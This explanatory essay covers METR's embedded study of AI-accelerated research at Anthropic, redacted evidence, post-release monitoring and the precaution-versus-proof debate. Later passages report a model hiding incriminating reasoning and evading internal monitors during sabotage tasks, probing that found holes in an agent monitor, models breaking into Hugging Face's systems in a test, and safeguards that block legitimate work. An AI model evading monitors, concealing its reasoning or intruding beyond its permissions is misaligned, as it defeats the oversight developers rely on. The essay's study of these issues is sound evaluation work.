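Outside assessors who have to rely on a developer's information need to see enough of it to notice what the developer has left out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

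By then METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and stayed for over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models.

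METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

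The study is better evidence than a survey of 16 people, because METR could compare what employees told it with records of what the company's models had achieved. But the index is built from benchmarks, which are increasingly saturated, and METR isn't sure how well the scores reflect messier work.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, such as estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved.

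Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

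The access did reveal information that outsiders couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless when the estimates are this uncertain, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number.

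METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low but, unlike the company, found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had itself become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

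### Who gets to see the evidence

Anthropic has pledged to use outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in the autumn of 2026. How useful such a pledge is depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined another part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that the company made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions. The November study involved much deeper access, but the public saw less of the evidence behind it.

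Legislators, like the public, have been unable to see the unredacted study. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November 2026. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic couldn't give the committee the unredacted study or the missing information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

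Commercial secrecy is a reasonable reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for showing it to only one organisation. If a second team examined the same records in confidence and reached the same conclusion, outsiders would no longer have to rely on METR's judgment alone.

### Evidence from use after release

Public use of a model can reveal things that no test covered, because millions of people try it on tasks that testers never considered. METR used this kind of evidence when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6.

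An absence of reports, like a red-team campaign that finds nothing, is weak evidence of safety unless someone would probably have noticed and reported the danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can automate AI research. If a model with that capability had an 80 per cent chance of prompting a credible report within three months, and a model without it had no chance, three months without a report would lower the evaluator's estimate to about 5 per cent. If the chance of a report were only 20 per cent, because a company that automated its research would probably keep quiet about it, the estimate would fall only to about 17 per cent.

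A clean record may also reflect the model's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It also provides no evidence about models that a developer uses only internally, which is one reason METR wanted data on unreleased models.

Developers can also monitor how a model is used. OpenAI runs a monitor whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues.

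Because real misuse is rare, most of the people interrupted by even an accurate monitor will be innocent. If 100 of 10 million tasks are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. OpenAI warns that its system may stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

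A monitor can miss things too. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when told to. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

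Monitoring is still useful because it can catch a danger that every earlier test missed. But some of the evidence comes only after people have had the chance to do harm, so monitoring works better for dangers that a developer can stop partway than for those that need only one successful attempt.

### Precaution or proof

The main objection to acting without proof is that precautions are certain to have drawbacks but may bring no benefit. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately intended, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. A hospital's security team might therefore have had to wait for a tool that could find the flaws in its network. If criminals already had another model that could find those flaws, the delay would have protected nobody and left the hospital exposed for longer.

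Precaution can also become automatic if tests can no longer rule out danger for any leading model, because a developer that always acts on doubt will then put every new model in its strictest category. The developer can no longer use the threshold to decide which models need the most attention. A rule that requires evidence would at least force developers to keep looking for it.

Supporters of precaution can reply that the danger may arrive before anyone can gather the evidence. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and METR concluded after testing Mythos 5 that it would have to write more hard tasks. A developer that waited for such tests before adding protections could leave a dangerous model in public use for months, and proof would be of little help after someone had stolen the weights or released a virus.

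OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports both sides. The company had proof by the time it released the model, so a policy of waiting for proof would have required the same protections at launch. Without the early warning, though, staff would have had 25 more days to work with Astra under weaker controls. Those days matter because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so during an internal test.

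The two cases suggest that precaution is easiest to justify when the protections are narrow. Anthropic could block detailed help with weapons with little effect on most Opus 4 users, even if the block turned out to be unnecessary. Restrictions on cybersecurity work are harder to justify because defenders often need the same help as attackers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting the pace of AI development generally, without requiring proof that any particular model is dangerous. White's letter describes Amodei's call for companies to "pace the frontier" and for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Slower progress would give testers more time, but it would also delay the benefits of better models, and a regulator would have to measure the speed to enforce the limit. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic,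 METR estimated the acceleration at about a factor of two, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
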